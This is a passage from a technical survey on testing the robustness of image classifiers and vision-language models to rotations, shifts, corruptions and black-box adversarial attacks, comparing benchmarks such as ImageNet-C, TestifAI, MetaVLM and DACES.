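Training with random settings solved most of the problem on MNIST but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 75.96% to 65.96%. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under grid search by 21 percentage points and left accuracy on untouched photographs at 76.14%. Standard ImageNet training already included random crops, which act like small shifts. Without these crops, accuracy under grid search was 16.52%.

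Voting helps when most of the copies get the right label. If each of five copies independently has a 20% chance of a wrong label, fewer than three are right only 6% of the time. If the chance of a wrong label is 60%, this happens 68% of the time, so voting increases errors. This may be why voting hurt the standard MNIST network. Voting also lowers accuracy on untouched pictures if the network handles rotated copies badly. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on them fell from 92.62% to 80.37%.

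*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that picks the transformed copy of an image that large pretrained models score as most likely, rather than taking a vote across the copies. The chosen copy should show the most typical view of the object. The paper reports that this makes CLIP more robust to rotations and changes in lighting without retraining.

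How the program fills empty areas can also affect the result. One CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated pictures with black edges was 59.87% accurate under a grid search that also used black edges. When the search instead filled the edges with a mirror image of the picture, accuracy fell to 40.55%. Such a network has partly learned to cope with black edges, so researchers should report how a rotation test fills the empty areas.

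### Penalising changes in the output

Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training by adding a penalty to the loss. For a picture x and a damaging transformed copy x′, the network minimises

L(x′) + λ·D(f(x′), f(x))

where D measures how much the network's outputs for the two pictures differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term rewards the right answer on the transformed copy, and the second rewards giving the same output for both pictures.

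On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under grid search from 71.17% to 77.47%, cutting errors by 22%. On SVHN, it raised accuracy from 90.35% to 92.71%. These gains may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose λ using accuracy on the test pictures. Increasing the number of random tries during training from 10 to 20 improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point with either of two penalties.

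The best CIFAR-10 result in the paper's main comparison, 78.93%, came from a version that used gradient search to choose the training copies. So a search that is poor at finding errors can still be useful for training. Testing with the much stronger grid search confirmed the improvement, so this wasn't another case of catastrophic overfitting.

The penalty also did better than an architecture designed for rotations. A network built to treat rotations by multiples of 90° alike had an accuracy of 16.85% under grid search on CIFAR-10. Training it on random rotations raised this to 71.64%, still below the ordinary network with the penalty.

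Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce accuracy on untouched pictures if data is unlimited and every version of a picture has the same true label. Their SVHN results are consistent with this: accuracy on untouched pictures rose from 95.48% under standard training to 96.13% with the penalty. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.11% to 90.41%, so the proof doesn't rule out lower accuracy in practice.

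### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks make fewer errors on unaltered pictures but remain sensitive to small shifts. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT, a family of vision transformers, on ImageNet with every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, or 169 positions. Pixels shifted off one side of the picture reappeared on the opposite side. A picture counted as correct only if the network labeled it correctly at all 169 positions.

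| Network | Untouched | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small with adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The half-pixel test moved pictures by up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps. Adaptive sampling selects which values to keep based on the picture, so whole-pixel shifts don't change the network's answer. Half-pixel shifts still cause errors, which a test using only whole-pixel shifts would miss. The alias-free version, which filters out fine detail before each shrinking step, resists both kinds of shift. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary XCiT-Small.

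Rotation can cause more errors than shifting in some recent models. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well DINOv2, an image model from Meta, outlines objects in photographs. Its score, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, was 0.762 on unaltered photographs, 0.760 after a wrap-around shift and 0.456 after a 90° rotation. That rotation is three times Engstrom and colleagues' limit, and the shift result is an average for one kind of shift, not a worst case.

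Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have similar weaknesses. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30° in each direction. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Qwen3-VL-2B with a different set of questions. The table compares how often a single alteration changed the answer with how many pictures had their answer changed by at least one alteration.

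| Model | Shift, per try | Shift, at least once | Rotation, per try | Rotation, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |

For GPT-4o, at least one of eight shifts changed the answer for 19% of pictures. If every picture had the same 8% chance of a changed answer on each shift, the figure would have been 49%, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of pictures, as the errors were in the older classifiers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models by late 2026 standards, so these figures may not apply to their successors. Making models larger doesn't seem to reliably fix the problem, since Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

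Rotation can also change the correct answer to a question, such as which way an animal is facing. Rosenfeld and colleagues used another AI model to separate these questions from those that rotation shouldn't affect, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. They then rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30°. Answers to the questions that depend on rotation changed more often, as expected, but many of the other answers changed too.

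Shifting or rotating an image can correct a classifier's error as well as cause one. In Wani and colleagues' tests, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. For rotation, the counts were 390 and 262. A tester who compared only overall accuracy before and after the shifts would see a small drop and miss most of the changed answers.

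## Testing combinations of transformations with TestifAI

Engstrom and colleagues found that rotating and shifting a picture together caused far more errors than doing either alone. A photograph from a moving car can also be dark, tilted and blurry at once, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test them all. TestifAI, a testing tool from 2026, tests one or two transformations at a time and predicts the results for three or four. It reports average accuracy, while other tools search for the combinations that cause the most errors. With both approaches, a wrong answer counts as an error only if the changed picture still matches its label.

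### Fixed suites

The first test suites for image networks used a fixed list of transformations. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) changed driving photographs in nine ways: brightness, contrast, translation, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It tested three of the best networks from Udacity's self-driving competition. These networks return a steering angle, and writing down the right angle for every scene is impractical. *DeepTest* therefore checked metamorphic relations, for example that the car should steer in much the same way when only the lighting changes, and found thousands of violations.

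DeepTest chooses its tests by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a threshold on at least one test picture. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every part of the code. On average, combining transformations doubled the coverage of manually collected pictures, but higher coverage doesn't necessarily expose more errors. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) cites later studies in which higher coverage often led to less natural pictures instead.

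Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added severity levels. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. For each kind of damage c, they add up a network's error rates E over the five levels s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

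CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds. For ResNet-50 it was 76.7%, with values from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass. On untouched photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet when they measured only how far each network's error rate rose above its rate on untouched photographs.

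A fixed test suite can't reveal weaknesses to transformations it doesn't include. ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Its companion set, ImageNet-P, includes small rotations and translations, in short sequences where the image changes slightly from frame to frame. ImageNet-P measures how often the predicted label changes between frames, so three changes in a sequence of 31 frames give a rate of 10%. This doesn't require the true label, but it misses errors that stay the same throughout the sequence.

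### How many tests a combination takes

ImageNet-C applies one kind of damage at a time. TestifAI lets the tester choose several transformations and a severity level for each. A test is a list of levels σ, so (2, 4, 2) could mean contrast at level 2, scaling at level 4 and blur at level 2. Its robustness score is the share of the N test pictures that the network still labels correctly:

r_σ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(T_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

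The bracket is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it isn't. This is ordinary accuracy on the changed pictures, including any that the network mislabeled before the change.

With three transformations and six levels each, where level 0 means no change, there are 6³ = 216 tests:

| Transformations in use | Calculation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 × 5 | 15 |
| Two | 3 × 5 × 5 | 75 |
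| Three | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 |

Running these 216 tests on 10,000 pictures takes 2.16 million runs of the network. Adding a fourth transformation raises the number of tests to 1,296, but only 171 of them use two transformations or fewer. Order can matter too, since blurring a picture and then raising its contrast can give a different result from doing the reverse. Testing every order would raise the number of tests from 216 to 916, so TestifAI uses only one order.

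### Predicting a result by multiplication

If the transformations acted independently, the 15 tests with one transformation would be enough to predict accuracy in the rest. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 under some level of contrast, 0.8 under some level of scaling and 0.7 under some level of blur. The predicted accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for contrast and scaling together, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three.

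The predicted accuracy can be too low or too high. If the 10% of pictures that fail under contrast are among the 20% that fail under scaling, and the combination causes no other failures, accuracy is 0.80 instead of the predicted 0.72. Blur and low contrast together may hide an outline that stays visible under either one alone, and accuracy is then lower than predicted.

The multiplication also counts the network's original errors more than once. One network in the TestifAI experiments was 82.2% accurate on untouched pictures. Two transformations that changed none of its answers would each score 0.822, and the product would be 0.676, although the true score for the pair would still be 0.822. Dividing the product by the accuracy on untouched pictures would remove this double counting. The double counting has little effect for a network that is 98% accurate on untouched pictures.

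Arif and colleagues propose checking independence with a χ² test. The tester runs the 75 tests with two transformations and compares each measured score r̂ with the product r:

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N)

With 1,000 pictures, a prediction of 0.72 and a measurement of 0.75, this test adds 0.0009/0.0002016, or about 4.5, to the sum. If the transformations are independent, each of the 75 terms averages 1, and a total above 96 should occur by chance only 5% of the time. That threshold is approximate because all the tests use the same pictures and so aren't independent of each other. The test also becomes very strict as the number of pictures grows. With 10,000, a gap of one percentage point adds about 5, so the test can reject predictions that are accurate enough to use.

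Even if every pair of transformations passes the test, multiplying the accuracies may not give the right accuracy for all three. For example, a set of pictures might contain four equal groups. The first survives every transformation, the second only contrast, the third only scaling and the fourth only blur. If a picture survives a combination whenever it survives each part, accuracy is 50% for each transformation and 25% for each pair, which is consistent with independence. For all three, the product is 12.5%, but the true accuracy is 25% because the whole first group survives. Arif and colleagues say only that independence of all three is likely in realistic cases.

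### Learning how transformations interact

When the transformations aren't independent, TestifAI trains a random forest on the results of tests with up to two transformations. Each training example consists of the severity levels applied to one picture and whether the network classified the changed picture correctly. Each tree in the forest splits the examples into small groups using conditions such as whether blur is above level 2. To make a prediction for a combination of severity levels, the tree finds the matching group and returns the share of correct classifications in it. The forest averages the predictions of 100 trees.

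The forest's only inputs are the severity levels, so it can predict the network's accuracy but not which pictures the network will misclassify. It also can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training results. If that lowest accuracy is 40%, from a pair of transformations, the forest can't predict 25% for a harsher combination of three. Its predictions for the harshest tests should therefore tend to be too high.

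Arif and colleagues tried this on four vision tasks and one language task. They used the first three transformations in each row for the main experiment and added the fourth later.

| Task | Test inputs | Transformations | Accuracy, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 98.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 94.7% |
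| Objects in driving scenes | 1,000 | Translation, scaling, contrast, brightness | 82.2% |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | Darkening, video-coding errors, blur, overexposure | 97.6% |
| Pairs of questions with the same or different meanings | 1,000 | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% |

They also ran all 216 tests on each task to check the predictions. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured score. This somewhat overstates the forest's accuracy, because it had been trained on many of the same tests. The 27 tests with every transformation at level 3 or higher are a fairer check, because none of them were used in training. The predicted average for this group was off by at most 0.109 on any task.

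The paper's main result is an aggregate error below 7%, which evidently doesn't hold for every group of tests. Averaging over all 216 tests can also hide a larger error on some of them. If the forest were 0.10 too high on all 125 tests with three transformations and perfect on the others, the overall average would be only 0.058 too high. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by comparing its predictions with real results for three transformations, and a tester hoping to skip those tests wouldn't have those results.

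Choosing training tests in order of complexity, starting with single transformations, seems to work well. A forest trained this way made smaller errors than one trained on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole set. Training on only single transformations and pairs gave errors about as small with four transformations as with three.

Skipping the 125 tests with three transformations saves 58% of the network runs. TestifAI can save more by stopping a test early. It runs the pictures in batches of 100 and stops once the accuracy has changed by less than 0.005 from batch to batch over a short window. Read literally, this rule requires the batches to have exactly the same accuracy, since accuracy on 100 pictures changes in steps of 0.01. Early stopping raised the saving to between 61.6% and 83% on four of the tasks and made no difference on the fifth. The full set of tests took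 47.3 hours for one task.

Arif and colleagues state that TestifAI needs a small number of meaningful severity levels, so it can't handle gradient-based attacks, and that it doesn't discover new kinds of transformation. It may also be wrong if three transformations interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair. They suggest running a few of the three-way tests when such an interaction seems likely, and adding such tests reduced the errors in their experiments.

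### What an average hides

Suppose a network misclassifies every picture under exactly one of the 216 settings, and these failures are spread evenly across the settings. Each test has an accuracy of 215/216, or about 99.5%, and so does the average. But an attacker who can choose the setting for each picture succeeds every time. A network that fails on one in 216 pictures under every setting, and never on the other pictures, would have the same average.

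The tester has to check, for each picture, whether any setting fools the network. The worst of the 216 scores isn't enough, because in the first case it is also 99.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast the average accuracy that ImageNet-C measures with the worst case that attacks measure. But their worst-case formula applies the same change to every picture, while most attacks choose a separate change for each.

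The difference can be very large in practice, as in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search on CIFAR-10. TestifAI records whether the classifier got each picture right in each test it runs, so a tester could look for pictures that fail at least once without running more tests. Early stopping would have to be off, because it leaves some pictures untested. The predicted tests have no results for individual pictures. When the worst case matters, Arif and colleagues suggest combining TestifAI with methods that pick out the inputs most likely to fail.

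### Searching for damaging transformations

Worst-of-k looks for the worst case by trying random settings. A search that learns from earlier tests can waste fewer of them. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, treat the choice of transformation as a gambling problem. A bandit is a learning algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A contextual bandit also receives a description of the situation before each choice. Their tool, Tetraband, works as follows:

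1. It draws a test picture and computes a list of features that describes it.
2. One bandit uses these features to choose a transformation, such as rotation or blur.
3. A second bandit, specific to that transformation, chooses its strength.
4. Tetraband runs the network on the changed picture and checks the metamorphic relation.
5. Both bandits learn from the result, with a reward for exposing a fault.

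The bandit has to balance using what has worked against trying other options. One simple rule is to choose at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the option that has worked best so far. Suppose rotation fools a network on 30% of animal pictures and blur on 5%. Choosing between them at random would find an average of 17.5 errors per 100 tests. With ε = 0.1, a bandit that has learned the difference chooses rotation 95% of the time and finds about 29.

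Spieker and Gotlieb applied Tetraband to pretrained networks for image classification and object detection. They recommend it for software that developers change and retest often, because the bandit can keep what it learned in earlier rounds. Tetraband can also search for the weakest setting of one transformation that still causes an error. The error rate it finds is a poor measure of accuracy in ordinary use, because the bandit is designed to favour transformations that the network handles badly.

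Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, search over combinations. Their tool, MetaVLM, can apply up to six small transformations to an underwater photograph:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Up to 5° either way |
| Scaling | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Contrast adjustment (histogram equalisation) | Limit of 1 to 2 |
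| Downsampling | 0.9 to 1 times |
| Horizontal shear | Up to 0.15 either way |
| Horizontal shift | Up to 3% either way |

MetaVLM searches for combinations of transformations that change the photograph as little as possible and the model's output as much as possible. It measures the change to the photograph by dividing each transformation's strength by its maximum and adding the results, so a rotation of 3° and a shift of 2% together score 0.6 + 0.67, or about 1.27. The search uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which keeps a population of candidate combinations, mixes and mutates the better ones, and favours those that no other candidate beats on both criteria.

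Yousaf and colleagues tested CLIP, which gave a confidence for each of four object classes, and BLIP, which gave the number of objects in each class. They used 30 photographs and compared MetaVLM with random search over ten runs. On CLIP, MetaVLM found a significantly better set of trade-offs for 16 photographs and a worse one for 1. Its advantage on BLIP was modest, with better results for 11 photographs and worse results for 7. The next table gives the share of tried combinations that produced a violation, meaning a change of at least 3 percentage points in one of CLIP's confidences or a change in one of BLIP's counts.

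| Transformations combined | CLIP, MetaVLM | CLIP, random | BLIP, MetaVLM | BLIP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 92.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 5.2% | 88.1% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 9.4% | 77.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 85.8% | 22.7% | 76.7% | 58.8% |

The random columns better indicate how sensitive the models are, because MetaVLM selects for large changes in output. Many of these violations may not be errors. CLIP's confidence in a class can fall from 80% to 77% without changing the most likely class, so a label-only attack would not detect the change. Enlarging a photograph by a factor of 1.3 and cropping it to its original size leaves only 59% of the original area in view. This may remove a fish near the edge and so change the correct count. Scaling alone accounted for 38.1% of the BLIP violations that MetaVLM found.

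### Checking that the label survives

A wrong answer on a changed picture counts against the network only if the picture is valid, meaning that people recognise it as something the network is supposed to classify, and still belongs to its original class. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. A scrawl that isn't a digit is invalid, while a 9 that has turned into a clear 4 is valid but has the wrong label, so the test could count a correct answer as an error.

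TestifAI leaves the choice of sensible transformations to the tester but offers a rough check on image quality. For pictures, it uses the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses another network to measure how far a set of pictures differs from the untouched ones. A forest trained on single transformations and pairs can also predict KID for larger combinations. Arif and colleagues judged by eye that values up to about 0.06 were mostly acceptable for one task. Two combinations whose severity levels both added up to 10 had values of 0.043 and 0.088, so total severity is a poor guide to image quality.

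KID has its own weaknesses. Arif and colleagues show that some pictures are recognisable while others with equal KID values aren't. On two of the five tasks, the predicted quality scores were off by about 0.1 on average, so a threshold as fine as 0.06 would be of little use there. KID also describes a whole set of pictures, but the label has to remain correct for each one.

The problem is worse for tools that create new pictures instead of applying a known transformation. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four such tools. DeepHunter makes repeated changes to pixels, brightness and geometry, guided by neuron coverage. DeepFault looks for neurons associated with errors and changes pixels to activate them. AdvGAN trains a network to produce misleading pixel changes, and SinVAD searches the pictures that a generative network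 can produce.

They ran each tool on 1,000 correctly classified pictures per dataset, in ten groups of 100. In the table, "errors" is the share of original pictures for which the tool found at least one error. LPIPS measures the distance between the original and the new picture using the internal outputs of a network. Lower values mean the two look more alike.

| Tool | MNIST, errors | MNIST, LPIPS | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, LPIPS | ImageNet, errors | ImageNet, LPIPS |
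|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 0.45 | 72.0% | 0.23 | 34.0% | 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 0.17 | 90.0% | 0.61 | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 0.12 | 83.8% | 0.29 | 32.0% | 0.30 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 0.29 | 52.3% | 0.56 | 100.0% | 0.94 |

SinVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is not meaningful because it came from invalid pictures, some of them completely black. Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more errors tend to produce less natural pictures. That fits the ImageNet results fairly well, but on MNIST, AdvGAN found the most errors and its pictures were the closest to the originals.

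The number of attempts matters as much here as it does for rotations. Only 6.0% of the pictures DeepHunter made from CIFAR-10 caused an error, yet it found an error for 72.0% of the originals, because it made many pictures from each. If every attempt had the same 6.0% chance, about 21 attempts per original would give that result. DeepHunter was also much slower than AdvGAN on ImageNet, taking 1,080 seconds per picture compared with 60.

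LPIPS doesn't measure whether a picture still shows the right object, so Maryam and colleagues asked people to judge this. They compared variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, each of which turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. For each model and task, the researchers generated 100 starting pictures and kept those that the classifier under test labelled as intended. A genetic algorithm then altered the latent vectors for up to 250 rounds, searching for changes that lowered the classifier's confidence in the intended class relative to the next most likely one. It stopped when the classifier first gave a wrong label.

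The researchers recruited 364 people through a crowdsourcing service, and two of them judged each picture that had fooled a classifier. The judges chose the class they saw or answered that the picture showed nothing of the right kind. Each survey included a question with an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. A picture counted as valid only if both judges agreed it was valid.

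Across all models, tasks and settings, 1,819 pictures fooled a classifier. The judges accepted 1,177 of them as valid, and only 634, or 35% of the 1,819, still showed the intended class. A tester who counted every wrong label as an error would have reported almost three times as many errors as the judges confirmed. For the larger of two step sizes, the table gives the number of pictures that kept their label out of all those that fooled the classifier.

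| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model was clearly the best on photographs and the worst on digits. Its raw error count on SVHN is misleading, because the model fooled the classifier from all 95 of its usable starting pictures, more than either other model, but only 4 of the resulting pictures were fair tests.

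Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps in the latent space harm validity or labels. That conclusion seems too favorable for SVHN, where the diffusion model's smaller steps had produced 15 fair tests out of 66. Ordinary rotations and blurs within sensible limits probably keep their labels much more often than these generated pictures do, but a tester can measure the share by having people check a random sample of failures. If 35 out of 100 kept their label, the true share is probably between about 26% and 44%.

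## Comparing attacks and transformation tests on one classifier

A tester who owns a classifier can run a label-only attack, the fast gradient sign method and a set of rotations on the same pictures. The attacks show whether there are errors close to pictures that pass every rotation. A search used in attacks to measure how far a picture is from the decision boundary can also measure how many degrees of rotation change its label. The results are comparable only if the tests use the same pictures, access to the classifier and budget. Even then, pixel attacks and rotation tests measure different weaknesses.

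### The same pictures

If a classifier already mislabels a photograph, an attack can count as successful without changing anything. Suya and colleagues therefore attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that all their target networks classified correctly. This also avoids an ambiguity about when an untargeted attack succeeds. Some researchers count any change in the predicted label as a success, while others count any label that differs from the true one. These definitions agree when the original prediction is right, but if the classifier calls a cat "fox" and the attack changes the label to "cat", the attack succeeds only by the first definition.

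A tester with a single classifier can run every method on all the pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Choosing pictures is harder when comparing several classifiers, because a set that they all label correctly leaves out every picture that the weakest one gets wrong. Many of the omitted pictures are probably close to the other classifiers' boundaries too, so the attacks may look weaker on this common set than on each classifier's own correct pictures.

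The fewer pictures a test uses, the larger a difference in success rate must be to mean anything. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points with 100 pictures and 3 points with 1,000. Zheng and colleagues checked how much BlackboxBench results depended on the choice of pictures by drawing five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with one photograph from every class. Success rates and query counts varied little between sets, and the attacks ranked in the same order. Results for individual pictures varied a lot, and some pictures resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries.

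Because pictures differ so much, it helps to compare two methods picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 520 of 1,000 pictures and another on 500. If the first succeeds on every picture that the second does, plus 20 more, it is almost certainly better on pictures like these. But if the first alone succeeds on 220 pictures and the second alone on 200, the gap of 20 could easily be chance, and a tester looking for errors would find more by running both.

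### The same access and budgets

An attack that receives more information than another doesn't always do better. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns the top label with its probability, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. As the number of queries grew, the adapted attack clearly beat the earlier one designed for this kind of access. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better still at most query counts. A fair set of baselines therefore includes attacks that ignore some of the available information. Likewise, given the same number of queries, a search that uses probabilities to choose rotations should have to beat worst-of-k, which can work from labels alone.

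Surrogate models are also a form of access. BlackboxBench includes 29 attacks that query the target, and Zheng and colleagues ran them with targeted and untargeted goals under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Among the attacks that use only labels, CISA, which approximates the target's gradients with a surrogate, had the highest success rates and the lowest average query counts in all four settings. RayS, which has no surrogate, was the best of the attacks based on random search. Zheng and colleagues conclude that surrogates are the most promising direction. That is reasonable advice for an attacker who has a good surrogate, but the comparison doesn't show that CISA would beat RayS without its surrogate.

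The distance has to match too. BlackboxBench runs most attacks under both distances, although some were designed for only one. This puts them on the same scale, but a poor result under the other distance is weak evidence of how well an attack performs under the one it was designed for.

The ranking of two attacks can change with the query budget, so a comparison at one budget can mislead. BayesOpt is a label-only attack that chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to the earlier ones. In Suya and colleagues' untargeted tests on Inception v3, it succeeded more often than RayS when queries were few. But its model becomes slower and needs more memory with every query. Suya and colleagues kept the query limits from the attacks' original papers, 1,000 for BayesOpt and 10,000 for RayS. When they plotted success against computing time instead of queries, RayS did far better.

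Which budget is fair depends on where the classifier runs. A commercial service may charge for each query or notice an unusually large number of them. A tester who runs the classifier on their own machine is limited only by time, so computing time is a more sensible limit than the number of queries. However, computing time depends on the hardware and on how well each attack is programmed. Suya and colleagues kept their timings comparable by using a single machine and running only one experiment at a time.

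Judging attacks by their number of steps can be just as misleading. Researchers who run iterated forms of the fast gradient sign method on surrogates usually stop after 10 steps for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues took 40 steps as the usual number and then let the attacks continue. The success rate of one attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another variant, SMI-FGSM, at the same number of steps, but it runs nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of images.

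They recommend running every attack until its success rate stops rising. This is difficult for a transfer attack, because the attacker can't see the target's outputs while working on the surrogates. In their tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before success on the target levelled off. Against one adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogates' loss kept rising. A tester who owns the target can plot the attack's success rate on it at each step.

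Some test settings are too easy to separate good attacks from bad ones. With a large enough budget, nearly all the transfer attacks approached 100% success on ordinary networks, but the best and worst differed by about 30 percentage points on an adversarially trained network. Easy pictures can also make an attack look better than it is. Square Attack's first query, a random pattern chosen before it has received any feedback, fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of the pictures. If an attack reaches 60% on such a set, its search accounts for only about 25 of those percentage points.

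A single summary number can also hide differences between results. Zheng and colleagues compare how hard networks are to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. By this measure, two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. But 500 queries with a 50% success rate give the same ratio as 900 queries with a 90% success rate. A plot of success rate against number of queries would distinguish the two cases.

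### Attacks that change rank between networks

An attack can also work well on one network and poorly on another. In their 2026 workshop paper *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos compared five untargeted label-only attacks, including their own, DACES, on 200 correctly classified pictures per dataset, with 30,000 queries per picture. DACES draws 23 random changes at a time and shifts its next draw towards those that cause an error with a small ℓ2 distance. Early in the search, while the changed pictures are still far from the boundary, it queries only the one closest to the original and treats the others as misclassified too. This lets it run 80% more rounds on the same number of queries.

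They scored each attack by the area under its curve of distance against queries, so a lower score is better. The scores below are in thousands, so a score of 123 over 30,000 queries corresponds to an average distance of 4.1. Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles to move closer to the original, and (1+1)-CMA-ES, a simpler method related to DACES, tries one change at a time.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Average, seven ImageNet networks | Average, four CIFAR-100 networks |
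|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 146 | 41 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 123 | 85 | 218 | 186 | 36 |
| CGBA-H | 378 | 79 | 103 | 304 | 32 |
| Triangle Attack | 191 | 162 | 381 | 257 | 85 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 214 | 161 | 380 | 255 | 91 |

CGBA-H was the best attack on VGG-16 and ViT and the worst on ResNet-50. A tester who used only CGBA-H would conclude that ResNet-50 is much more robust than ViT, while one who used only HopSkipJumpAttack would conclude the opposite. Duwe and colleagues suggest that attacks designed for one shape of decision boundary do badly on others. That may be right, but CGBA-H clearly beat HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50 in Reza and colleagues' own tests. Different weights, different image preparation or a problem running the code could each explain the conflict. It is worth reproducing one of an attack's published results before relying on it.

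Duwe and colleagues claim that DACES has the best average performance on both datasets, but its average on CIFAR-100 is third. HopSkipJumpAttack had the best (lowest) score on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, with areas between 5,000 and 7,000, but its average was worse than CGBA-H's because of one poor result on ViT. Duwe and colleagues also tuned DACES with automatic configuration software and ran the other attacks with their original settings, which may explain some of DACES's advantage on ImageNet.

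The speed advantage of DACES is easier to believe, since it averaged 25 seconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 75 for CGBA-H, 126 for Triangle Attack and 301 for (1+1)-CMA-ES. Triangle Attack led on ResNet-50 up to about 3,000 queries, so the ranking also depends on the query budget.

A tester can avoid choosing between attacks by running several and keeping the smallest change for each picture. On ImageNet, the five attacks together reached an average distance of 1.44, compared with 2.26 without DACES. DACES therefore found much smaller changes than the other four for some pictures, which is a better reason to include it than its place in the table of averages. Combining attacks uses the queries of all of them, so the fair comparison is with a single attack given the same total number of queries.

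### From boundary distance to minimum severity

A transformation test can measure a boundary distance too, in degrees of rotation or radius of blur instead of pixel changes. For a picture x with true label y and a transformation T of severity s, the minimum severity is

s*(x) = the smallest s > 0 for which f(T_s(x)) ≠ y

The smallest transformation that makes a classifier fail is more informative than a pass or fail at one setting. Two classifiers may both fail on a photograph turned by 30°, but one may start failing at 4° and the other only at 28°.

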